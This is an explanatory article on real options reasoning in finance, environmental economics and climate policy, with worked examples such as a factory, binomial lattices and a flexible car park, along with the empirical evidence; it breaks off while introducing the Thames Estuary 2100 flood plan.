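# Real options reasoning: what it is worth to be able to wait, expand or abandon

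## How waiting for information gets its value

A real option is the ability, without the obligation, to take a later step in a project or policy, such as starting, enlarging or stopping it. Real options reasoning puts a value on that ability. It applies when some steps are irreversible (impossible or very costly to undo) and the people deciding will know more later. It developed separately in corporate finance and environmental economics. Writers have since applied it to climate policy and to arguments about advanced AI, where opposing sides both use it.

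The basic question is when an investor should put off a project that already looks profitable. Business students learn to invest whenever net present value (NPV) is positive. NPV is the value today of a project's expected gains minus its costs, with later amounts discounted. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argued that this rule is wrong when a firm cannot get its money back and is free to wait. A steel plant, for example, can only make steel. If demand for steel falls, the owner can sell the plant only to other steel companies, which face the same bad market, so the money is sunk.

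Stewart Myers, a finance scholar at MIT, named the idea while studying why firms borrow less than the tax advantages of debt would suggest. His working paper *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976) divided a firm's market value into the value of the assets it already has and the value of its chances to invest later. Such a chance resembles a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The firm exercises the option by investing, and the price is the amount it invests. The published version (Myers, 1977) called these chances "real options". They can make up much of a firm's value. *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* (Pindyck, 1986) cites Kester's estimates for 15 firms, in most of which the assets in place accounted for half of market value or less.

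### A factory worth building, but not yet

The standard textbook, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), gives the example of a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will go to 300 or 100, with equal odds, and stay there. The discount rate is 10%. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through the example's numbers.

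If the firm builds now, it earns 200 this year and on average 200 in every later year. The later earnings are worth 2,000 today, so the NPV is 200 + 2,000 − 1,600 = 600, and by the usual rule the firm should build.

Suppose the firm waits a year instead. If the price has gone to 300, the factory is then worth 3,300 (300 at once and 3,000 for all the years after), and building it brings a profit of 1,700, or 1,545 in today's money. If the price has gone to 100, the factory is worth only 1,100, so the firm doesn't build and loses nothing. Since the two prices are equally likely, waiting is worth half of 1,545, or about 773. That is 173 more than building now is worth, and this difference is the option value, the amount the firm gains by keeping its choice open.

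The 173 gained by waiting combines two gains and a loss, all in today's money. Paying the 1,600 a year later saves 145.5, but missing this year's sales loses 200. The other gain comes from not building if the news is bad. A firm that waits a year and then builds whatever it learns has a one-in-two chance of spending 1,600 on a plant worth 1,100. That loss of 500 is 454.5 in today's money, so avoiding a one-in-two chance of it is worth 227.3. Without this gain, waiting would lose 54.5.

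The calculation only averages outcomes, so it doesn't depend on aversion to risk. Hedging doesn't remove the reason to wait either. Pindyck, who uses the same factory example with every figure halved, points out that a firm could lock in the NPV of building now by selling widgets in the futures market, but that NPV would still be lower than the NPV of waiting.

The same example shows why financial option pricing applies to the right to build. Suppose an investor holds that right and also sells 8.5 widgets short, promising to deliver widgets that must be bought at next year's price. If the price rises, the right is worth 1,700 and the widgets cost 2,550. If it falls, the right is worthless and the widgets cost 850. Either way the package is worth minus 850, so it carries no risk and must earn the riskless 10%. After allowing for the 170 cost of holding the short position for a year, the package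 earns that return only if the right to build is priced at 773, the same figure that simple averaging gave.

The firm should build at once if the factory costs less than about 1,283, because the sales lost by waiting would then outweigh the protection that waiting gives. At the original cost, it should also build at once if the chance of the good price is above 88%.

### Only the bad news counts

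If the good price were 400 instead of 300, building now would be worth 1,100 and waiting 1,273. Both figures are higher than before, but the gap between them is still 173. If the good price stayed at 300 and the bad price were 50 instead of 100, the value of building now would fall to 350 while the value of waiting stayed at 773, widening the gap to 423.

Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, called this the "bad news principle". For a given current return, the willingness to invest today depends on how bad the possible bad news is, not on how good the possible good news is. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the rule that a firm should invest now only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the commitment will turn out to be a mistake, times the expected size of the mistake. In the factory example, delay costs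 54.5 (the lost 200 less the 145.5 saved) and the probability times the size of the mistake is 227.3, so the firm waits. So a project with a small positive NPV can be worth starting today while one with a very large NPV is worth deferring.

Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why possible good news doesn't affect the choice between building now and waiting. A firm that builds now and a firm that waits for good news both collect the profits that follow it. They differ only in that the first also earns profits before the news arrives, while the second postpones the cost of building. Maoz concludes that if a government caps profits only above the level at which firms would enter anyway, the project loses value but the timing of entry doesn't change.

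Bernanke wanted to use the principle to explain slumps. In one of his examples, energy exporters form a cartel that may not last, and investors can put money into energy-using or energy-saving machines. Capital looks better than idle funds in every period, but investment can still collapse because whichever machine investors choose may prove to be the wrong one. The published version, Bernanke (1983), describes how such an event temporarily raises the returns to waiting and so produces an investment cycle.

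### How high the bar rises

In most markets the uncertainty does not end after a year. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) let a project's value V fluctuate indefinitely and asked how high V must rise before an investor should pay a fixed, sunk cost I. One of their examples was a canal through Everglades National Park. Because a government can reverse a decision to postpone the canal but cannot undo the damage of digging it, the benefits should exceed the costs by some margin before work starts.

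The margin follows from a short argument. Suppose the investor decides to act when V first reaches some level C. The payoff will be C − I, but it arrives at an unknown date and has to be discounted. For a value that moves in the way McDonald and Siegel assumed, the average discount factor is (V/C)^b, where b is a number above 1 that depends on the market. A higher C brings a larger payoff and a longer wait. The level that makes (C − I)(V/C)^b as large as possible is

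V* = I × b/(b − 1),

where b = 1/2 − (r − d)/s² + √[((r − d)/s² − 1/2)² + 2r/s²].

Here r is the interest rate and s is the volatility, meaning how widely the project's value is expected to fluctuate, as a percentage per year. The term d is the yearly payout, as a share of V, that the investor forgoes by waiting, much as the holder of a stock option goes without the dividends. Dixit and Pindyck's book made this the standard model. With r at 4%, the formula gives these thresholds, as multiples of cost:

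| Volatility | Payout forgone 4% | Payout forgone 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Under the usual NPV rule, every cell would be 1.0. Pindyck calls volatility of 20 or 30% conservative for many projects, so the gap is not limited to extreme cases. The right to invest also has value when a project only breaks even. McDonald and Siegel consider a project worth exactly its cost, with an interest rate of 2%, volatility of about 14% and no expected growth. They find that the right to invest in it is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost. Even if the project's value is expected to shrink by 5% a year, the right is still worth 6.3 cents per dollar.

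More uncertainty therefore raises the value of the opportunity but also makes the owner slower to use it. The effect of the interest rate depends on what is held fixed. If d stays fixed, a higher r raises the threshold, because a cost paid in the future has a lower present value. McDonald and Siegel instead hold the project's expected growth fixed, so a higher r also raises the cost of waiting, and the threshold falls for an investor indifferent to risk.

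The rule rests on strong assumptions. The value V moves by random percentage changes with constant drift and volatility, without jumping. The cost is known, the investment is completely irreversible, and the opportunity never expires. (If it does expire, there is in general no such formula, and analysts use numerical methods such as lattices.) Some traded asset must also move in step with the project, so that the discount rate can be derived from market prices. If there is no such asset, as with a completely new product, the same equations hold, but the analyst has to choose the discount rate, and Pindyck concedes that no theory identifies the correct one without restrictive assumptions about people's preferences. Outside commodity markets, this seems to seriously limit how literally anyone should take a figure like 2.0.

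The best investment rule can also require more than a single price threshold. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, consider an investor who can build either a small gas plant or a large nuclear one. Around the electricity price at which the two look equally good, there can be a band where building neither is best, even at prices where the investor would build at once if only one of them were on offer. A fall in the price to the bottom of the band then triggers investment in the gas plant.

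### Quasi-option value

Environmental economists reached a similar idea earlier. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to clear a forest or flood a valley when nobody yet knows what it is worth intact. Arrow and Fisher used the term quasi-option value for the part of the value of not yet committing that comes only from what the decision-maker will learn before the next choice.

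The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that a government could turn into farmland. Keeping the forest permanently yields 320 if it proves to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for now and clearing it later yields 140 either way. If the two cases are equally likely, a planner who must settle the whole plan today keeps the forest, because that yields 190 on average, compared with 140 from clearing it later. A planner who can find out what the forest holds before deciding its future keeps it in the good case and clears it in the bad one, which yields 230 on average. The extra 40 is the quasi-option value. Clearing the forest immediately is therefore justified only if farming would yield more than 230, rather than the 190 required under an ordinary cost-benefit comparison.

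The OECD chapter also warns that environmental economics has a third, older concept called "option value". This is the difference between what people would pay in advance to keep something available and the benefit they expect from it. It can be negative and, unlike the other two concepts, depends on people's attitude to risk.

Economists disputed for some years whether quasi-option value is the same as Dixit and Pindyck's option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two were formally equivalent, which would have let environmental economists use the methods of finance. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the value of new information, which is the quasi-option value,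 and the value of postponement alone.

In the factory example, waiting a year is worth 545 if the firm learns nothing and builds regardless, and 773 if it learns before deciding. The difference, 227.3, is the quasi-option value. Waiting without learning is worth 54.5 less than building now, and subtracting that loss from 227.3 gives the 173 gained by waiting.

If this year's price rises to 500 and the future is unchanged, building now is worth 900, well above the 773 from waiting, so the Dixit-Pindyck value drops to zero. The quasi-option value is still 227.3, because it does not include this year's revenue. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* concludes from such cases that quasi-option value has little use in applied work. Quasi-option value does fail as a decision rule on its own, but a forest agency may well have the narrower question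 of how much the coming information is worth if the forest is left standing until it arrives, and quasi-option value measures that.

### When waiting is worth little

In the threshold formula, V* falls towards I as d grows, so the decision rule approaches the ordinary NPV rule. In the factory example, waiting is no longer worthwhile once this year's sales would bring in more than about 373.

Rivals can have the same effect. Preemption means acting early so that a rival does not act first, and Pindyck gives the example of a market large enough for only one firm. Suppose building now would keep a competitor out, but waiting a year might let the competitor take the whole market. If the chance of that is above about 22%, the value of waiting falls from 773 to less than the 600 from building now. McDonald and Siegel model a similar threat to an innovator without a patent, whose project could suddenly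 become worthless if someone else brings out a better version. For an investor indifferent to risk, a higher chance of such a loss lowers the threshold for investing. Waiting also has little value when a patent or mineral lease is close to expiry.

The remaining condition is that the information must arrive whether or not anyone acts. The analysis so far has assumed this kind of learning by waiting, in which the widget price becomes known as time passes. But much knowledge comes from learning by doing, which requires someone to act, for example by building or deploying. If the firm could discover the demand for widgets only by selling some, it would learn nothing from a year's delay, and its position would be worth 545 instead of 600.

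The value of waiting depends on how much of the uncertainty will go away, and how soon. Bernanke compares an investor's beliefs to an urn of white and black marbles, to which each new observation adds one. The next marble shifts the proportions a good deal and is worth waiting for if the urn holds few marbles, but it hardly matters if the urn holds thousands. Uncertainty that nobody expects to shrink soon therefore has no effect on the decision whether to wait.

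### Do people value waiting?

Real options theory describes how investors should act. Most of the evidence that they act this way comes from land and minerals, where prices are recorded and the money invested clearly cannot be recovered.

Laura Quigg (1993), in *Empirical Testing of Real Option-Pricing Models*, examined about 2,700 land sales in Seattle in the late 1970s. Quigg estimated what each plot would be worth if the owner put up the best building immediately, and found that a model that included the option to wait explained the sale prices better than these estimates did. The option accounted on average for 6% of the land's value, and the prices implied a volatility of 18 to 28% a year for individual properties. The 6% premium measures something different from the rule that tells investors to hold out for twice the cost. The premium shrinks to nothing as a plot becomes ripe for building,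 so one would expect a low average if many of the plots were nearly ready.

*Option Valuation of Claims on Real Assets*, by James Paddock, Daniel Siegel and James Smith (1988), treats an offshore oil lease as an option on developed reserves, with the cost of development as the exercise price. The paper mainly offers a valuation method and covers less of how companies behave. Pindyck points to the behaviour of oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict. Companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them. The theory predicts this pattern, although companies that expected prices to recover might have done the same.

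*The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Kellogg, 2014) provides a sharper test because it measures expectations separately from behaviour. Kellogg compared records of oil drilling in Texas with the oil price volatility that traders expected, which he inferred from the prices of options on oil futures. When expected volatility rose, companies drilled less, and the size of the response was consistent with a model of optimal timing. Canadian copper mines give a similar result. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* derives the copper price at which a mine should add capacity and finds that the theory explains both the timing and the size of actual investments. An earlier version of the paper reports a test that rejects the plain NPV rule.

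Evidence on public goods is thinner. The OECD chapter describes a survey by Corrigan and colleagues of 158 people about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa. It estimated how much compensation people would need to commit now instead of taking another year to learn what the improvement was worth to them. The estimate was more than 75% of what they would pay in total, but the sample was small and the questions were hypothetical. Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified conserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but that it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation right, for example by counting the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

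## Valuing projects that can be staged, expanded or abandoned

Waiting to invest is one real option. Others arise once a project is running, when its owner can often sell it, enlarge it or shut it temporarily. These options can make it worthwhile to start a project that would otherwise lose money. Analysts usually value them with a binomial lattice, a diagram in which the project's value moves to one of two levels in each period.

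### A one-year lattice

Suppose a project is worth 100 today and in a year will be worth either 150 or 66.7. The riskless interest rate is 5%, and the project pays out nothing in the meantime. It costs 110, so its NPV is −10 and it fails the ordinary NPV test. But at the end of the year the owner will also have the right either to sell the project for 90 or to pay 60 to make it 50% larger.

The right to sell brings 23.3 if the value falls to 66.7 and nothing if it rises. An investor can get the same payoffs by selling 28% of the project short and lending 40, which grows to 42. If the project rises, buying back the 28% costs 42 and leaves nothing. If it falls, buying back costs 18.7 and leaves 23.3. The short sale brings in 28 of the 40 lent, so the package costs 12.0. The right to sell must also be worth 12.0, or traders could make a riskless profit.

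Analysts usually get to this figure by a shortcut. They find the probability of a rise at which the project would earn the riskless 5% on average, giving it an average value of 105 next year. This probability, called the risk-neutral probability, is 0.46. They use it to average the payoffs of any right attached to the project, then discount the result at 5%. The right to sell is therefore worth 0.54 × 23.3 / 1.05 = 12.0. The right to expand pays 15 if the project's value rises (half of 150, less the 60) and nothing if it falls, so it is worth 0.46 × 15 / 1.05 = 6.6. Together, the two rights raise the NPV from −10 to +8.6.

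The 0.46 is not a forecast. Investors may well believe that the chance of a rise is 60% and so expect a return of 16.7%, with the part above 5% as their reward for bearing risk. The price of 100 already reflects their belief and their dislike of risk. An analyst who used the 60% and discounted the right to sell at 16.7% would value it at 8.0, a third too low. The higher rate suits an asset that shares the project's risk, but the right to sell pays when the project does badly, much like insurance.

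In a longer lattice, the analyst works out the payoffs at the last date and then repeats this step backwards, one period at a time. At each point the owner either exercises the right or keeps it, whichever is worth more. If the right to expand lasts two years, the project can end up worth 225, 100 or 44.4, and expanding is worthwhile only at 225, where it brings 52.5. After one good year, expanding at once would bring 15, but keeping the right is worth 23.0, so the owner waits. The right is then worth 10.1 today instead of 6.6. Working backwards also accounts for cases where using one right rules out another. An owner who sells the project in the first year can't expand it in the second, so adding up separately calculated values can give too high a total.

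### When nobody trades the project

The 100 in this example was a market price, and most corporate projects don't have one. The Datar-Mathews method, developed by Vinay Datar of Seattle University and Scott Mathews of Boeing, starts from estimates that a company's engineers and sales staff can supply. In *Valuing Risky Projects with Real Options*, Mathews demonstrates it on a proposed air freighter. A computer repeatedly draws figures for the project's profits and launch cost. It discounts the profits at a rate that reflects their risk, and the launch cost at a lower rate. It then subtracts the cost from the profits, but records a zero if the cost is higher, because the firm would not launch. The option's value is the average over all the draws.

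Suppose a launch costs 20 million and profits could range from 4 to 34 million, with 8.5 million the most likely figure, all in today's money. If the odds fall in a straight line from their peak at 8.5 million to zero at 4 and 34 million, profits average 15.5 million, and a firm that committed to the launch now would expect to lose 4.5 million. But profits exceed 20 million about 26% of the time, by 4.7 million on average, so the right to launch only in those cases is worth about 1.2 million. The firm could sensibly spend up to that much on a study that revealed the profits beforehand. A study that only narrowed the range would be worth less.

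Thomas Copeland and Vladimir Antikarov (2005), in *Real Options*, also use a lattice, but they replace the missing price with the project's own value. The analyst first values the project on the assumption that managers can never change course, and treats that value as if it were the price of a traded asset. Copeland and Antikarov reason that nothing follows a project's value more closely than the project itself. The analyst then estimates the volatility of that value, builds a lattice from it, and adds the decisions.

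Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, objects to both the standard approach and Copeland and Antikarov's revision of it. The standard approach requires a traded portfolio that matches the project in every outcome. Borison sees little reason to expect one for a particular factory or research programme, since firms presumably make such investments because the market doesn't already offer them. Copeland and Antikarov's method doesn't need the match, but its figures have almost no connection with market prices. It prices the project and the option consistently with each other, but both prices may be wrong. Borison gives the example of a firm drilling for buried IBM share certificates. A firm using this method would build a spreadsheet of IBM's business instead of looking up the share price.

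Borison also values one natural gas field in five ways. The firm can buy and develop the field for $175 million, or pay $20 million for the right to do so in two years.

| Method | Net value of buying now ($ million) | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Option formula, using a similar gas company's share price | −18 | Buy neither |
| Option formula, using the analyst's own estimates | +50 | Buy the option |
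| Copeland and Antikarov's method | +147 | Buy the field |
| Decision tree, using the analyst's own estimates | +299 | Buy the field |
| Market data for the gas price, own estimates for the amount of gas | +50 | Buy the option |

The spread is alarming, though not all of it comes from the methods. The first two rows are based on 100 billion cubic feet of gas and the other three on an average of 145 billion, and the discount rates also differ. Borison prefers the last method, which James Smith and Robert Nau developed in the 1990s. It uses market prices for the risks that investors can hedge and judgement for the rest. This approach seems clearly right for a project that depends heavily on a commodity price.

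Defenders reply that the objection would rule out ordinary NPV as well as real options. An NPV estimates what investors would pay for a project's cash flows, so it too presumes that traded securities could match those cash flows. Arnold and Shockley (2010), in *Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance*, conclude that a manager who refuses to price an option because the project isn't traded has no grounds for trusting the project's NPV either. Their example is an untraded claim that pays 30 in a boom and nothing in a slump. One traded security costs 10 and pays 20 in a boom and 5 in a slump, and another costs 9 and always pays 10. Buying two of the first and selling one of the second gives the same payoffs as the claim, so the claim is worth 11.

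This shows that the two methods rest on the same assumption, but a manager still needs a good estimate of the project's value to use either one. An estimate of 100 could easily be 10 too high. If the project in the lattice were really worth 90, with the same percentage moves, its NPV with both rights would be −1.3 instead of +8.6.

### A garage with stronger columns

Engineers often face the simpler question of whether to pay extra now for a design they can change later. de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang (2006), in *Real Options by Spreadsheet*, answered it for a multi-storey car park modelled on one at the Bluewater shopping centre in England. They expected demand for 750 spaces on opening day and 750 more each decade. Each floor holds 200 cars. A space brings in $10,000 a year when it is in use and costs $2,000 a year to run whether it is used or not.

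If demand followed the forecast exactly, six floors would be the best size, with an NPV of $6.24 million. The team then simulated 2,000 possible courses of demand, in which the forecast could be wrong by half in either direction. The six-floor garage was worth only $2.87 million on average, because it can stand half empty when demand is weak but can't take more than 1,200 cars when demand is strong. Five floors did slightly better, at $2.94 million.

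The flexible design has four floors, with footings and columns strong enough to carry more. The stronger structure adds 5% to the initial building cost, or about $0.7 million. In the team's spreadsheet, the owner adds a floor whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years running.

| $ million | Six floors, fixed | Four floors, strong columns |
|---|---|---|
| Initial investment | 22.74 | 14.48 |
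| Average NPV | 2.87 | 5.12 |
| NPV in a very bad case | −24.68 | −12.62 |
| NPV in a very good case | 13.78 | 14.80 |

De Neufville and colleagues put the value of the flexibility at $2.25 million, the difference between the two averages. Measured against the best fixed design, it is $2.18 million, still about three times the cost of the columns. They discounted everything at 12% instead of using risk-neutral probabilities. The same shortcut undervalued the right to sell in the lattice, so the second decimal place means little. The advantage of the approach is that the people who approve buildings can follow it. Governments use similar triggers in long-term flood defence plans.

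### Small stakes in new businesses

Business strategists took up the idea without most of the mathematics. In their version, a firm facing an uncertain market makes a small investment that gives it the right to make a larger one. If the market disappoints, the firm loses only its small stake. In 1991 Bruce Kogut described joint ventures as options to expand into a market or technology whose prospects are still unclear. In 1993 Edward Bowman and Dileep Hurry described chains of options, in which each investment gives the firm better access to the next opportunity than its rivals have. *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, by McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, reviews this work and adds that managers first have to recognise that they hold such an option, often in resources they acquired for another purpose.

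McGrath (1997), in *A real options logic for initiating technology positioning investments*, extended the theory to early projects that position a firm in a new technology. A firm developing a technology can increase the value of its own option by spending money to improve the technology's prospects, whereas the holder of a share option can't improve the company behind the share.

Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that this difference also causes problems. Paying in instalments limits losses only if the firm stops paying when the news is bad. A share option makes stopping easy because it has an expiry date and a market price that its holder can't influence. A research project usually has neither. If the engineers miss a target, they may still reach it with more time, and if one group of customers rejects the product, another may want it. Because a firm can never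 prove that a project could not succeed, and can always find new goals for it, people rarely all agree that an open-ended project has failed.

The structure of a firm makes this worse. An executive with twenty projects sees each one as an option, but the managers of a single project have their careers tied to it and tend to see more promise in it. At one technology firm, staff told Adner and Levinthal of a "death row" of projects that the company had formally decided to end but kept sparing. Continuing can even be reasonable at each step. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes a "rational escalation" that sunk costs produce. Because money already spent no longer counts, the remaining cost may look small beside the possible gain, even in a project that nobody would start afresh.

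In the lattice, the right to abandon by selling for 90 contributes 12.0 of the 18.6 that turned the project from a bad investment into a good one. If the firm would sell only a quarter of the times it should, that right is worth 3.0, and the NPV with both rights is −0.4.

Adner and Levinthal accept that strict deadlines, milestones and a fixed target market would solve the problem, but the firm would then discard whatever a failed project had taught it about other uses. They therefore think real options suit overseas factories and licences better than the development of new technology.

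McGrath and colleagues answer that abandonment is only one form of flexibility. A firm can also change a project's size or direction, so they argue that a project with many possible uses has option value. They also object to fixing the stopping rule at the start, when the firm knows least, because what it learns later should change the rule. They add that firms have other ways to stop a project, such as replacing its leaders, announcing a spending limit, or giving the evaluation to people who did not launch it.

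Their main example is a team that planned to install Bluetooth systems in public places. The plan required a large, irreversible investment and assumed that millions of people would own suitable devices within three years. After discussions with McGrath, the team switched to small markets where customers would pay for what the technology could already do. The company later closed the separate venture and moved the work into an existing business. Having spent little made this easier.

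In their rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) complain that their critics treat the difficulty as poor implementation, even though an efficient way of stopping has a strategic drawback of its own. They have the better case on valuation. Redirecting a project can be worth a lot, as the Bluetooth team found, but nobody can estimate the value of uses that nobody has thought of yet. A valuation that includes the gains from stopping should at least state what would make the firm stop. Their criticism does little to weaken the looser version as advice on how to design a project.

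### Piloting as a third choice

A firm can also run a small trial instead of waiting or committing itself. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models these three choices for a company considering an AI system while the available AI keeps improving. Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI. In the model, a system's yearly benefit is the quality of the AI multiplied by the company's skill in using it. A company that deploys now pays the full cost and starts earning, but its system captures only part of later improvements. A company that waits can decide next year, when it knows how good the AI has become. A pilot costs a little and earns nothing, but it raises the company's skill before that same decision.

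In Tewari's illustration, full deployment costs 2, a pilot costs 0.12, and the quality of AI is 1 today and 1.8 on average next year. Running a pilot lowers the quality above which deploying next year is worthwhile from 2.5 to 1.67. If an installed system captures a fifth of later improvements, the pilot is the best choice, worth 0.117, compared with 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for immediate deployment. If the system captures four fifths, immediate deployment is the best choice, worth 0.358.

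Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay deployment. If expected quality next year rises from 1.8 to 2.4 and the system still captures a fifth of improvements, the value of deploying increases by 0.114, while the value of piloting increases by 0.609. Greater uncertainty around the same average raises the value of both piloting and waiting.

A pilot beats waiting only if the skill it builds adds more to the value of next year's decision than the pilot costs. In the first case above, the skill adds about 0.22. A demonstration that teaches the company nothing it can use with a later system would not be worth even 0.12. These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the company knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it. It also assumes that the company drops the project whenever deployment would not be worthwhile, which Adner and Levinthal doubt. Tewari recommends deciding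 beforehand which observable condition leads to deployment and which to abandonment, since a pilot without such a rule can become a permanent expense.

### What firms do

While the land and oil studies concerned the decision to begin, gold mines provide evidence on stopping and restarting. Closing and reopening a mine both cost money, so an owner should keep an open mine running through small losses and leave a closed one shut until the gold price is comfortably above running costs. Alberto Moel and Peter Tufano tested this in 2002 using data on 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. Closures and reopenings depended on the gold price, its volatility and the mines' costs, much as the theory predicts, and mines tended to stay open if they were open and closed if they were closed. But the decision to close a mine also depended on how well the firm's other mines were doing, which a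 model of a single mine leaves out.

The evidence on staged investments is mixed. McGrath and Nerkar examined US pharmaceutical patents from 1979 to 1995, mainly those of 31 leading firms, and found that the firms' moves into new research areas fitted options reasoning. If operations abroad work as options, firms that have them should have less downside risk, but a 2000 study by Jeffrey Reuer and Michael Leiblein found no such reduction. Patents show that firms acquire options, whereas downside risk depends on whether firms use them, so the two findings are compatible and the second gives some support to Adner and Levinthal.

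Few companies seem to do the formal calculations. In a survey of 392 chief financial officers that John Graham and Campbell Harvey published in 2001, about 27% said they always or almost always took real options into account. In Stanley Block's 2007 survey of large US companies, 14% of respondents used real options analysis, and in a 2015 survey of the largest Scandinavian companies the figure was 6%. The questions and countries differ, so these figures don't establish a decline. Low use of the formulas doesn't contradict the gold mine results, because a mine owner can put off an expensive closure in the hope of a better price without calculating what the option to wait is worth.

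## Climate decisions where both acting and waiting are hard to undo

A firm that puts off building a factory can usually still build it next year, but a government that puts off cutting carbon dioxide emissions can't take back what the country emits in the meantime, and much of that gas stays in the air for centuries. Cutting emissions is also hard to undo, because a power company that replaces its coal plants with wind farms can't recover the money if warming turns out to be mild. The lasting effect of emissions favours early cuts, while the sunk cost of clean equipment favours delay. Kolstad (1996) worked out the theory of this conflict in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, and economists have disagreed about which effect is stronger.

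### When lasting emissions justify earlier cuts

Emitting a tonne of gas differs from felling a forest because people can make up for it by emitting a tonne less later. This weakens the argument, which Arrow, Fisher and Henry's work on forests and valleys seems to imply, that a planner who expects better information should emit less today. If people learn that warming is worse than they expected, they can cut emissions further than they had planned. Today's emissions limit their choices only if the news is so bad that they would like to emit less than is possible, which means less than zero if they have no way of taking carbon dioxide out of the air.

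Suppose a country gains 10e − e²/2 from emitting e units in a period, so it would emit 10 units per period if emissions did no harm. After two periods it suffers damage of kT²/2, where T is its total emissions and k is either 0 or 1, with equal odds. If the country won't learn k before the second period, its best plan is to emit 5 units in each period. If it will, it should emit 6 units in the first period, then 10 in the second if k is 0 or 2 if k is 1. The country can emit more at first when it expects to learn k, because it can postpone some cuts until it knows whether they are needed.

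The bad case could also be rarer and worse, with a one-in-20 chance that k is 10 and no damage otherwise. The average k is the same, so a country that learns nothing still emits 5 units in each period. A country that learns k before the second period emits 6.7 units in the first. If k is 10, it emits nothing in the second, when it would prefer to remove carbon dioxide. If it could do so, at a cost given by the same formula with e below zero, it would emit 9.1 units in the first period and remove 7.4 in the second if k were 10. Being unable to remove carbon dioxide therefore lowers first-period emissions from 9.1 units to 6.7. It made no difference in the milder example because the country never wanted to emit less than 2 units.

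Carbon removal therefore weakens the case for early emissions cuts, but only to the extent that people can count on having enough of it at an affordable cost if climate damage turns out to be severe. Removing carbon also would not rebuild an ice sheet that had already been lost.

### Why the models disagree

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that the simplest model of global warming doesn't meet the conditions Larry Epstein derived in 1980 under which the prospect of better information favours caution. General theory therefore can't settle whether that prospect is a reason to cut emissions more or less now. When they added learning to an empirical climate model, it was usually a reason to cut less.

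Kolstad's simulation in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) found no significant effect from the build-up of greenhouse gases and a small one from sunk spending on abatement. It also suggested that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one, because it gives firms less reason to sink money into long-lived equipment before anyone knows how bad the damage will be.

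Pindyck modelled climate policy as a single lasting commitment. In this model, more uncertainty about either the economy or the climate justified a longer wait, because adopting the policy commits society to the whole cost of lower emissions, while a short delay adds only a little to the greenhouse gas already in the air. The result depends heavily on the policy being all or nothing. A government that can raise or lower a carbon tax each year commits itself to much less.

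Anthony Fisher and Urvashi Narain reached the opposite ranking. In their model, lower emissions can help avoid a catastrophe, and the build-up of gases affects today's choice more than the sunk cost of equipment does.

A threshold can also reverse the effect of learning. Suppose the gains from emitting are the same, but instead of gradual damage there is a one-in-five chance that total emissions above 8 units cause a loss of 100. A country that will never learn whether the threshold exists should ignore it and emit 10 units in each period, because limiting the total to 8 would mean giving up gains of 36 to avoid an expected loss of only 20. A country that will find out after the first period should emit 8 units first and stop if the threshold is real. It gives up gains of 12 on average and removes the risk. The prospect of information lowers today's emissions because a country that has already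 emitted 10 units can't use what it learns.

Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, counts both sunk costs and political inflexibility as reasons to delay, and notes that the reasons to delay often outweigh the reasons to act early. Sims has re-examined that result for a tipping point that policy can avoid. Models with avoidable catastrophes seem closer to the real problem, but their results depend on how likely and how costly the modeller assumes the catastrophe to be.

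The argument for delay is also weaker if clean technology gets cheaper as more of it is built. If each doubling of the total number of units built cuts the cost of a unit by a fifth, two doublings bring it from 100 to 64. Early buyers may lose money on their units, but a country that later learns it must cut emissions quickly can do so more cheaply. One country might reasonably wait for others to pay for those doublings, but if every country waits, the doublings won't happen.

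Cutting emissions can itself produce information, a form of learning by doing. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* applies this to sceptics who want to know what drives warming before they support any action. Changing the level of emissions would help reveal the cause. A cut and an increase would both be informative, but nobody could undo the increase, so even a sceptic has a reason to prefer the cut. But the climate responds slowly and temperatures vary from year to year, so the experiment might take decades to give a clear answer.

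### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

People who plan flood defences learn mainly by waiting, since the sea will rise whatever they build. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, has operated since 1982. Upstream walls hold back ordinary high tides, and the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for the barrier, closes the gates when it expects a tide to come over those walls. Downstream, higher walls have to withstand storm tides without the barrier's protection.

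The barrier's designers used climate assumptions from the early 1970s. A major change to the defences takes 20 to 30 years, according to GIZ's *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024), so the agency and its partners began a review in 2003, long before the barrier was due to wear out. They published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012.

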